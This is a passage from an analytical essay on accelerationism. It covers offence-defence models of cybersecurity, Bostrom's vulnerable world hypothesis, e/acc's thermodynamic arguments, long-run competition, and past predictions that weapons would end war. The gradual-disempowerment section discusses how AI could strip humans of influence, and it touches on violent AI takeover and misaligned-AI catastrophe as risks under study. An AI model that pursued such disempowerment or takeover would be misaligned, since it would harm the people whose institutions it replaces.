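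On the other hand, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. If the defender finds 90 flaws but fixes only 18 of them, an attacker who also finds 90 has about 74 to use. Nine are true zero-days, and the other 65 or so are already on the defender's repair list. In this version, more effort on both sides always helps the attacker. The curve turns down only if the defender fixes more than half of what it finds.

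### New flaws and faster repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the search. They conclude that defenders would seem to have a decisive long-run advantage if tools can find large majorities of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their work to organisations that lag behind in security, also applies the claim that flaws are finite only to a fixed system. It cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though AI may also help them design safer products.

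Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year, and defenders find and fix half of all open flaws each year. The number of open flaws settles at 40 rather than falling to zero, because at that point defenders fix 20 a year and programmers add another 20. If AI doubles the amount of code people write, and the flaws double with it, the number settles at 80. To hold it at 40, defenders would have to fix every open flaw every year.

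Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when someone either patches it or exploits it. In their example, making new flaws, attacks and patches all four times as frequent leaves the queue the same length but raises successful attacks from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Speeding up everything except patching raises them to 13.23. (These totals look too low. In the first case five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so attackers must eventually get the other 2.5. The fourfold increase is right whatever the starting figure, because the same events simply happen four times as fast.)

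Whether a fourfold increase is bad depends on where the extra flaws come from, since each flaw is as likely to end in a break-in as before. People who have four times as much useful software might put up with four times as many break-ins, and if the faster pace only works through a fixed stock of flaws sooner, the total number of break-ins doesn't change. Speed still helps less here than it did against state risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where doubling the speed halved the danger. The danger here comes with each flaw, so speeding up both sides equally doesn't reduce it.

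Speeding up attack and defence equally can leave defenders worse off. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers working on an open flaw attract others. Defenders have to discover the flaw, which then waits in a queue for repair. In the starting case, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and can patch 1.0 per unit of time while 0.8 arrive, which leaves spare patching capacity of 0.20. Both the discovery rate and the spare capacity exceed the attackers' growth rate, yet attackers exploit an average flaw 34 times before it is patched.

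Cosandal and colleagues then double the powers of each side. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50, while the crowd grows at 0.55. The expected number of exploits becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long that they draw enormous numbers of attackers. The crowd's growth rate is the rate at which attackers recruit others minus the rate at which they finish and leave. It more than triples because recruitment doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the leaving rate stays at 0.25. The result depends heavily on that fixed leaving rate. If attackers also finished twice as fast and twice as many flaws arrived, the average would stay at 34 exploits per flaw. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, in which attackers lose interest in a flaw as time passes.

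Despite these doubts, the slower of the two steps, discovery or patching, still determines how much attacker growth the defenders can withstand. A defender who gets a much better tool for finding flaws, but has the same few engineers to repair them, may gain very little.

Attackers can also give up, which improves the outlook for defenders. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate, multiplied by its repair rate, passes a threshold. This threshold rises with the value of a break-in to the attacker and falls with the cost of searching. Below the threshold, the chance of a break-in is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of the threshold that the defender has reached. The chance is 50% for a defender a quarter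 of the way there and 10% for one 81% of the way there.

On this model, a defender can be safe without finding every flaw, and doubling the speed of repair halves the rate at which the defender must find flaws. Attackers may respond to the defender's first improvements by searching harder, so attacks may not decline immediately. If more of the economy comes to depend on software, break-ins become more valuable and the required rate of discovery rises. The result applies only to attackers who weigh costs against gains, as a criminal business does.

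### Whether defenders adapt in time

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, thinks that people who predict disaster from new weapons usually leave out the defender's response. He compares them with the writers who predicted, most loudly in the early 2000s, that oil production would peak and civilisation would collapse. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, but civilisation didn't collapse. The forecasters had projected rising prices but assumed that nobody would respond to them. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker who can use $150 worth of vegetable oil instead will switch. The new oil price is therefore the most that any buyer will have to pay, and many will pay less by switching.

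Tabarrok applies this to assassination. In the nineteenth century an assassin had to get close to a president, but accurate long-range rifles later made it possible to shoot from a distance. The Secret Service responded by buying an armoured car and putting presidents behind bulletproof glass, so far fewer presidents were killed than the rifles alone would suggest. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any protection that worked and cost less than the carrier. The more damage a new weapon could do, the more defence is worth buying, so on Tabarrok's account a shift towards offence mostly leads to extra spending on defence, and much less to extra destruction.

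Defenders lose at most the value of what the weapon would destroy or the cost of stopping it, whichever is smaller. That limit may still be high. If the cheapest protection for a $10 billion carrier costs $9 billion, the navy keeps its ship but spends almost as much as the ship is worth. The limit also holds only if defenders can pay for protection. A government can buy its president an armoured car, but a small hospital that faces a ransom demand may have a great deal to lose and no money to hire security staff.

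Tabarrok's argument also depends on time, because the plastics maker can switch to vegetable oil gradually, but a defender may have to adapt quickly. If the balance shifts more slowly than both sides adapt, they can stay roughly matched for a very long time, as foxes and rabbits do. If it shifts faster than one side can adapt, that side may lose for good before its defences improve. Space matters too, because in open country some rabbits can hide and the population recovers, whereas local extinctions are common in a small sealed habitat. A country that loses a few ships can likewise learn from the loss, which is impossible after an attack that kills everyone.

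In *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2012) gives a reason to expect defenders to adopt new technology later than attackers. He describes a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era who gets a car and escapes in it. The town's police have to decide that they need a car, find the budget, choose a model, buy it, and work out training and policies. If only one town does this, the robber moves to the next. Schneier thinks the same thing happened with the internet, where new criminal groups set up within about a decade of its commercialisation and the police spent most of a decade catching up. Defenders also have to cover every line of attack, while an attacker needs only one.

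At a conference that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2012*, Schneier added that the time of the greatest technology ever is also the time of the greatest security gap. Simple arithmetic shows how faster change could produce such a gap. Suppose defenders need two years to answer each new method of attack. If a new method arrives every ten years, they are exposed for a fifth of the time. If one arrives every three years, they are exposed for two thirds of the time, and if one arrives every two years or less, they are always exposed. In that last case there is no equilibrium, even though defenders can answer each individual attack.

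For an accelerationist, then, much depends on whether the two years shrink too. A later essay, listed on Schneier's website under *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, considers this question for AI. Large organisations delay updates to test them first, because an update might break something. According to the essay, defenders gain the advantage if AI can write patches faster and test them on a simulated copy of the system. Otherwise, attackers still have time to exploit flaws before they are patched. But even if AI can do this, software vendors currently control when patches come out, and licence agreements would have to change before customers' own AI agents could repair the programs they run.

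Schneier lists exceptions to this delay. Fingerprinting, car immobilisers and house alarms helped defenders at once and were no use to criminals. Police radio helped both sides, but it helped the police more. So the delay depends on the kind of technology and on who has to agree before anyone can use it.

### When one success is enough

Even a defence that nearly always works is inadequate if a single failure is catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Most people would never have used the method, but some would have, for revenge, for extortion, or just to see what would happen, and they would have destroyed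 many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

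If each actor able to cause a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others, then the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe with n such actors is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 100 actors, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. With 10,000 actors, a defence that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the chance to about 1%. If the technology then became cheap enough for a million people to have it, the chance would rise to 63% again.

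The amount of protection needed depends on how destructive each successful attack would be. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people and a year's work. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape and civilisation might well survive. If the result is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years. Halving the number of people who want to carry out such attacks might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many willing people a future technology would require.

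A vulnerability of this kind begins with a discovery and can end when protection becomes affordable, which is how accelerationists expect a transition period to go. But Bostrom points out that protection may never come, as may be the case for nuclear weapons. The world would then stay vulnerable unless technology went backwards or institutions changed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defensive saturation would be impossible. Tabarrok's argument would not help either, because defenders would be willing to pay almost anything for protection but would have none to buy.

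Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive such inventions would require both far stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost any attack while it is being prepared. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings in real time. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because, he says, they are well known. One of them is that a government with that much power could itself be a tyranny.

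The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the danger itself. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs, aircraft or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. His request for data is fair, and the figure of 0.01% a year above is only illustrative. But past trends can't rule out something that would happen at most once, and a technology that made mass killing easy would not appear in any data series until somebody invented it.

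### Why a middling balance can be worst for states

The same state may attack one year and defend the next. In the model that Bressler, Trager and Dafoe present in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, but they can do better under a strong offensive advantage than under a middling one. The second result conflicts with the assumption of most scholars that states are worse off the easier it is to attack, since easy attacks bring fear, arms races and war.

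In the model, two identical states each decide how much of their resources to spend on arms and whether to attack. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms d, the attacker wins with probability m × a / (m × a + d), where m is the offence-defence balance. When both sides have equal arms, the attacker wins half the time at m = 1, three times out of four at m = 3, and one time in four at m = 1/3.

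When m is very low, attacking is hopeless, so both states stay at peace and spend little on arms. As m rises, they need larger forces to deter each other, and peace becomes expensive. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter an attack, and war is the only equilibrium. So far this agrees with the usual view. But once m passes 1, further increases make the outcome depend more on who attacks and less on who has the bigger army. At equal arms, an attacker who adds 1% to its forces raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points if m is 1, 0.19 if m is 3, and 0.09 if m is 9. States therefore spend less on arms. In a fuller version of the model, wars also end sooner, because campaigns are less likely to bog down.

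Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where warlords fought one another for more than a century from about 1467 because none of them could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better organisation then made conquest easier, three successive leaders unified the country, and some 250 years of peace and relative prosperity followed. China's Warring States period ended similarly in 221 BC, after a campaign of only nine years.

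The result depends on states caring enough about the present to hold something back from their armies. If they valued the distant future as much as today, they would spend everything on arms in any war, and a stronger offensive advantage would not reduce that spending. The result also fails if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth having, as may be true between nuclear powers, because peace is then the only equilibrium whatever the balance between attack and defence. Leaders misjudge that balance, usually by overrating attack. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980. Bressler and colleagues stress that states which unite voluntarily get the benefits of unification without the war.

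Awkwardly for accelerationists, the result implies that states starting with attack strongly favoured, and slowly acquiring better defences, would become worse off before they became better off. That might be a reason to get through the intermediate stage quickly. But welfare in this model is the total for both states, and the loser of a war gets nothing from then on. Because the two states are identical, the total is the same whichever wins, so the model does not distinguish between a continent unified by a brutal ruler and one unified by a humane ruler.

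## Arguments about who survives long competition

Some accelerationists expect competition to favour the morally better side if it goes on long enough. If they are right, good actors will eventually hold the advantage, as step (b) of the accelerationist argument requires, even if a particular technology helps bad actors at first. But long competition may select only for success at competing, in which case the winners could be good, bad or not even conscious.

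### The argument from thermodynamics

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, e/acc founders Jezos and Bayeslord base their optimism on physics. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter receiving energy from outside can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and shed it as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. On this account, evolution is a special case of the same principle, because living things do this well and do it faster as they multiply. Intelligence is a quicker version, because an animal that can notice where food is doesn't have to wait for its descendants to evolve towards it. The founders also see states and companies as larger organisms that compete for resources, which capitalism directs to those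 that are useful to civilisation. They therefore want to follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics supports much less than this. England's work builds on a theorem by Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. If the process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then roughly

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT),

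where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process for which Q/kT is 10 is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which is why ash does not turn back into wood. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal. Comparing two different futures requires further terms, including how easily the system can reach each of them. And a forest fire turns free energy into entropy far faster than the forest does, so if the universe has a preference of this kind, it may well be for the fire.

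Jezos and Bayeslord also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They take it as a reason to let many experiments run and to distrust top-down control. But fitness here only means success at leaving copies, and the theorem applies to parasites as much as to their hosts.

Even if the physics were right, it would show only that something tends to happen, while the founders' argument also requires it to be good. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor says it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to younger living things, and then explains the chemistry of soil. Everything the doctor says about chemistry could be true without giving her family any reason to accept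 that she should go untreated.

The founders make one claim that would narrow the gap. They tell people not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If so, competition would at least preserve beings who can enjoy their lives. But their only support for this is the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence grows past a certain scale. Some of their supporters argue instead that resisting the universe is futile. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make the outcome good, and the movement could do little except change when it happens.

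Nick Land accepts much the same process of selection but doesn't promise that it will benefit humanity. In a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, he rejects the thesis that an AI at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Land argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that uses it for anything else. On this view, survival, resources and self-improvement, which other writers regard as means, are the only ends that last, and human values are a passing stage. Land's position is more consistent than the e/acc version because it doesn't depend on selection benefiting anyone. But it makes the good actors win by definition, and it gives people who don't already value intelligence for its own sake no reason to welcome the result.

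### A rich society with nobody in it

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how free competition could keep producing more intelligence while removing everything that people value. Bostrom does not find evolution's record so far very reassuring, because any creature able to look back on its own history must belong to a lineage that produced thinking creatures, however unlikely that was.

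In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people learn to copy human minds onto computers. These minds, called uploads, can copy themselves quickly, so their population soon grows and they have to compete hard for work. To save effort, they start to hire specialised modules. An upload that needs its accounts done buys time on an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to study its goals and make its decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, so over time they lose out to the others.

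The modules then become standard parts that firms can combine in any profitable way, and the most profitable combination may no longer resemble a whole mind. If consciousness depends on that kind of organisation, it disappears. The economy would be far more advanced than today's and would keep inventing and growing, but nobody would be there to benefit. This could happen without anyone intending harm, since each step is a purchase that suits the buyer. Bostrom presents this as a possibility without estimating its probability, and nobody knows whether a collection of modules would be conscious. In a second scenario, consciousness survives, but art, play, humour and friendship disappear because they take time away from work.

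A small difference in efficiency is enough to decide a long competition. Suppose 99% of wealth belongs to uploads who take some leisure and whose wealth grows by 4% a year, and the other 1% belongs to uploads who take none and whose wealth grows by 5%. After a thousand years the leisured group holds less than 1% of the total. It would still be enormously richer than at the start, so losing the competition need not mean dying out. Its survival depends on whether the winners let it keep its property, and whether they bid up the price of things nobody can make more of, such as land.

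Bostrom's remedy is what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. The singleton would change which ways of living thrive, for example by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient ones and subsidising the ones worth having. A single country could not do this for long, because it would lose ground to countries that did not. The founders of e/acc likewise expect a free and adaptive system to outperform a controlled one in the end, but they conclude that control is futile, whereas Bostrom concludes that it has to be global.

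An authority strong enough to overrule competition everywhere would be about as dangerous as the competition itself, because it could lock in the values of whoever ran it. It would also have to be in place before the most competitive groups became strong enough to block it.

### Whether patience wins

In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) thinks it is essentially a mistake to picture a future of cut-throat competition and vanishing empathy. He imagines one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both have the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, and both will put off spending until they have secured a share. Kindness therefore does not disadvantage someone who plans far enough ahead.

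He thinks history looks different for two reasons that may not last. First, animals plan badly, so they evolved a direct drive to reproduce. Second, nobody can reliably pass on values. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff, whose opinions slowly pull it back towards everyone else's. Neither limit would apply to machines that planned well and copied their values exactly.

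Christiano argues that selection rewards patience. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Patient people save four fifths of their earnings, so their wealth grows by 4% a year, while everyone else saves one fifth and their wealth grows by 1%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they have about 16% after a century and 78% after two.

Christiano's argument also depends on what patient people want, since they are not necessarily kind. He thinks people's wishes for the distant future are more generous than their wishes for next week, partly because people who think about the far future tend to favour judgments that others would praise. He guesses that, by his own values, a future guided by humanity's combined long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than one guided by his own, and probably not a thousand times worse. He also suspects that altruists would create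 most of the world's value even with only 1% of the resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large numbers of happy people.

The argument's most obvious condition is secure property. If the patient savers above faced a 3% chance each year that someone would seize everything they had, their expected growth would fall from 4% to about 0.9%, slightly less than the spenders'. The argument also requires that the savers' successors want the same things and that nobody ends the contest early. When a commenter questioned such assumptions, Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, which his argument did not address. He put the chance that people would handle this well between 50% and 90%. He also conceded that a short-sighted competitor could still win through "some irreversible victory like killing everyone else".

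Compounding also takes time, and after 20 years the patient group in the example has still not reached 2%. Faster growth would raise the group's returns, so acceleration does not automatically hurt patient people. It hurts them if it shortens the time until somebody can make a permanent decision by more than it shortens the time they need to build up their share.

The most damaging objection is that fanatics can be patient as well. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the contest with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

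dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate. A group gains whenever it spreads faster than average, whatever it believes. In Crawford's example, patient altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics, who also care intensely about the distant future but want something terrible, start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists rise to just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics overtake them. By the twentieth period the equation puts the fanatics at about 99% and the altruists back near 1%.

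Crawford finds it implausible that fanatics would always spread faster, but no more plausible that altruists would. Nazism and Maoism both spread quickly when people were frightened and wanted to belong to something, and a disruptive transition might well create those conditions again. Altruists also tend to be cautious about drastic, irreversible steps because they worry about the consequences, while a ruler who thinks only about the next few years may take such steps without hesitation. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to put a probability on the outcome. That seems right, and it leaves Christiano with a weaker result than he wanted. He gives a good reason to think that caring about others need not be a handicap, but he doesn't show that altruists are likely to win.

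### When institutions stop needing people

Most people have never owned enough to influence the world by saving, so their influence has come largely from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation. Voting and boycotts are visible ways of steering these systems, but the systems' dependence on people may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

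In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and police officers who obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute part of the growth of responsive government to this need. Their nearest existing example of a government without this need is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. It can leave its citizens untaxed and largely ignore them, as long as it keeps the army and the elite loyal. Culture has been limited in a similar way, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

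AI that can do almost any job would weaken each of these ties. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. As wages became a smaller share of the economy, companies would have less reason to make things for people to buy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would gain little from educating its citizens, and it could put down protests with machines that never refuse orders. An ideology hostile to humans could last because it would no longer need human believers.

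No AI has to seek power or disobey anyone for this to happen. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state supports everyone out of AI profits, people come to depend on it for their whole income at a time when it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over what the economy does, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

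This account weakens the historical case for optimism even if the severe outcome never happens. The long improvement in living standards that Steven Pinker documents happened while institutions needed healthy and educated people. If that need caused much of the improvement, the record is a poor guide to a period when institutions no longer need such people.

The most detailed published reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems own nothing by default, and competition gives nobody a reason to change that, because an investor can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push them down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them. The reply expects power to concentrate in a few owners,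 executives and officials. Its guess is that a future in which the technical problem of aligning AI is solved but all humans still lose control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A few dozen people run the leading governments and companies, and with honest AI advisers they should see their own downfall coming and agree to prevent it.

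In the discussion below the reply, a defender of the paper answered that ownership is only as good as the state that enforces it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their powers through force or fear of it. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. On that reading, the history is a better analogy for a violent takeover by AI than for a gradual loss of human power. A further comment argued that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, so a population that lives entirely on property has much more to fear from a single theft.

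The critic has the stronger argument that some humans would keep control, since the people at the top have strong reasons to hold on to it. The dispute matters less than it seems for everyone else, because both sides expect most people to lose influence. The few who kept it might be good actors, but neither account describes anything that would select for good actors.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe mutually reinforcing forces but, in Jedlička's view, omit the movements and conflicts that would push back. Fear of advanced AI could also cause an upheaval long before the technology arrives, just as customers who believe that a bank is about to fail will make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval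 a social singularity.

This objection is strong for the early years but weakens later, because a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers. People have the most bargaining power before AI can replace them, and would have to use it then to secure lasting rights or a share of the capital. Faster automation leaves them less time to do so, a drawback that is missing from models where a single planner looks after everyone.

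### Agreement and trade

Good actors might not need to win if the winners came to agree with them or were willing to compromise. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill examine both possibilities in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so a comfortable future could still fall far short.

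They doubt that people will converge on the right values. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last, just as two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress also owes a lot to people who protested and went on strike on their own behalf, which animals such as chickens cannot do. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain, however badly anyone treats them.

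Wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill also accept Christiano's argument that patient people may come to own more, but they argue that patience can serve selfish or mistaken aims, and that someone may make the important decisions before patient people have had time to build up their wealth.

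They are more hopeful about trade. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both sides thinking the world is better or their moral obligations are better met. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter. On the largest scale, a majority that wanted a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way could keep that galaxy and leave the others to a minority that wanted as many happy lives as possible, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for.

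Groups with different values can also gain by pooling their resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, each controls half of all resources, and a society with both takes 10% more resources to build than a society with only one. If each group builds its own society, it gets 50% of what it could have had with all the resources. If they build a shared one, each gets about 91%. The gains are much smaller when two groups want all available resources for incompatible purposes. For example, worshippers of rival gods would gain less from cooperating with each other than either would from cooperating with an environmentalist.

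Threats could destroy these gains. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture many of them unless an animal lover pays. Carrying out even a few such threats could be disastrous if bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose a unit of resources spent on cruelty does ten times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If 10% of resources go to carrying out threats and the other 90% are spent well, the total is 90 − 100 = −10, and the future is worse than nothing. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they have to those who do.

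Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, since it may be that none of them holds the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority most wants. Good actors can therefore do well without winning, but only if they keep enough that others want to bargain with them, and if something enforces the bargains and prevents extortion. That would take more government than the founders of e/acc would like, though possibly much less than Bostrom's singleton. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5% to 10%.

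## Past predictions about new technologies and what followed

Theories about long competition are hard to test, but some definite predictions about particular technologies are old enough to check. Several inventors expected their inventions to make war rarer or impossible, and they were too hopeful. Well-informed people in the 1960s were too gloomy when they feared that twenty or more countries would soon have nuclear weapons and that famine would kill hundreds of millions. These mistakes bear on steps (b) and (c) of the accelerationist argument, that the new equilibrium will favour good actors and that the damage on the way will be bearable.

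### Weapons that were supposed to end war

Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862. He explained why in a letter quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*. In Indianapolis in 1861, he had watched troops leave for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come back, and he noticed that most of the dead had died of sickness. He thought that if a gun let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred", countries would need much smaller armies, and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

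Gatling wrote this twelve years after the Civil War, so he may have remembered his motive as better than it was. Civil War Guns' *The Gatling Gun* (2018) finds that he told a slightly nobler version in his old age. During the war he offered the gun to any buyer, including the Confederacy. In August 1877, just after a major railway strike, his company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad that one Gatling "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear". Harry's Place's *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the letter.

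Gatling's reasoning works only if one side has the gun. In 1882, 370 British troops with a few Gatlings held Alexandria for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian soldiers. Three years earlier, a single Gatling had killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes. But an army must be large enough to beat its opponent, and when both have machine guns, neither can safely send fewer men. Both sides had machine guns in the First World War, and both fielded millions of soldiers. Disease did eventually stop being the main killer of soldiers, as Gatling had hoped, but this was due to sanitation and medicine.

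Hiram Maxim, who built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884, seems to have had no such hopes for it. In the usual story, which Invention & Technology's *Machine Gun* (2010) repeats, a friend told him to forget electricity and get rich by helping Europeans cut each other's throats. Maxim did predict that war would end, but he expected aircraft to end it. His signed 1909 article, preserved in Papers Past as *Why War's Out of Date*, argued that nothing could stop an attack from the air, so even the most powerful nation would have to expect the destruction of its cities. He was confident that within ten years the three great European powers would be able to say there would be no more war. The First World War was fought within those ten years, ending five months before they were up. Maxim died in 1916, as the battle of the Somme was ending. American Heritage's *Hiram Maxim* calls that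 battle the most stunning demonstration of his gun.

Orville Wright had expected peace for nearly the opposite reason. In a letter of June 1917, printed in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, he recalled that he and his brother had thought the aeroplane would make further wars "practically impossible". Pilots would see armies moving, surprise attacks would fail, and no country would start a war against an equal if the only way to win was to wear the enemy out. The French Peace Society had thought so too, and had given the brothers medals for their invention. During the war, each side could see what the other was doing, as Wright had expected, and he blamed the deadlock on this. In an interview in spring 1917, quoted by HistoryNet, he said that European governments would never have gone to war if they had foreseen the deadlock.

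Also in 1917, Wright predicted that 10,000 aeroplanes would let the United States end the war within ten weeks (Sunday Magazine, *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks*). The two claims are compatible, because the deadlock depended on air forces of about equal size. But the second claim gives every government a reason to build more aeroplanes than its neighbour, which is unlikely to lead to peace.

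In Zurich in 1892, Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses, according to *Memoirs of Bertha von Suttner* (1910). Once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, he said, civilised nations would probably recoil in horror and disband their troops. He didn't rely on this happening. In January 1893 he wrote to her that he wanted to found a prize for progress towards peace, to be awarded every five years for thirty years. He expected a relapse into barbarism if, by then, states had not reformed the system by all agreeing to turn against whichever of them attacked first. Europe went to war in 1914 with no such agreement in place.

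The Spectator's *Invention and War* (1908) doubted such predictions, complaining that people had often been told inventions would make war impossible, "with so little support from experience". That complaint was justified, but the article also assured readers that casualties in war were still falling, six years before the start of the First World War, which killed about nine million soldiers. Ivan Bloch, a Polish financier, had predicted that stronger defences would turn every great battle into a stalemate. The article dismissed him because the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had seemed to refute him. The Western Front later made his prediction look much better, so how accurate a forecast seems can depend on when someone checks it.

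Maxim, Wright and Nobel understood their inventions fairly well, but they wrongly expected governments to foresee how destructive a war would be and avoid it. In 1914, alliances drew countries into one another's quarrels, war plans rewarded whoever mobilised first, and most governments expected to win quickly. Luck also played a part, since Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassin got his chance when the driver took a wrong turning.

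### How far nuclear weapons spread

A hydrogen bomb can destroy an army corps roughly as Nobel imagined. No nuclear power has disbanded its troops, although fear of nuclear weapons has probably made these countries more careful with one another. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India attacked bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

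In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were about six by 1970, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. SIPRI counts nine today.

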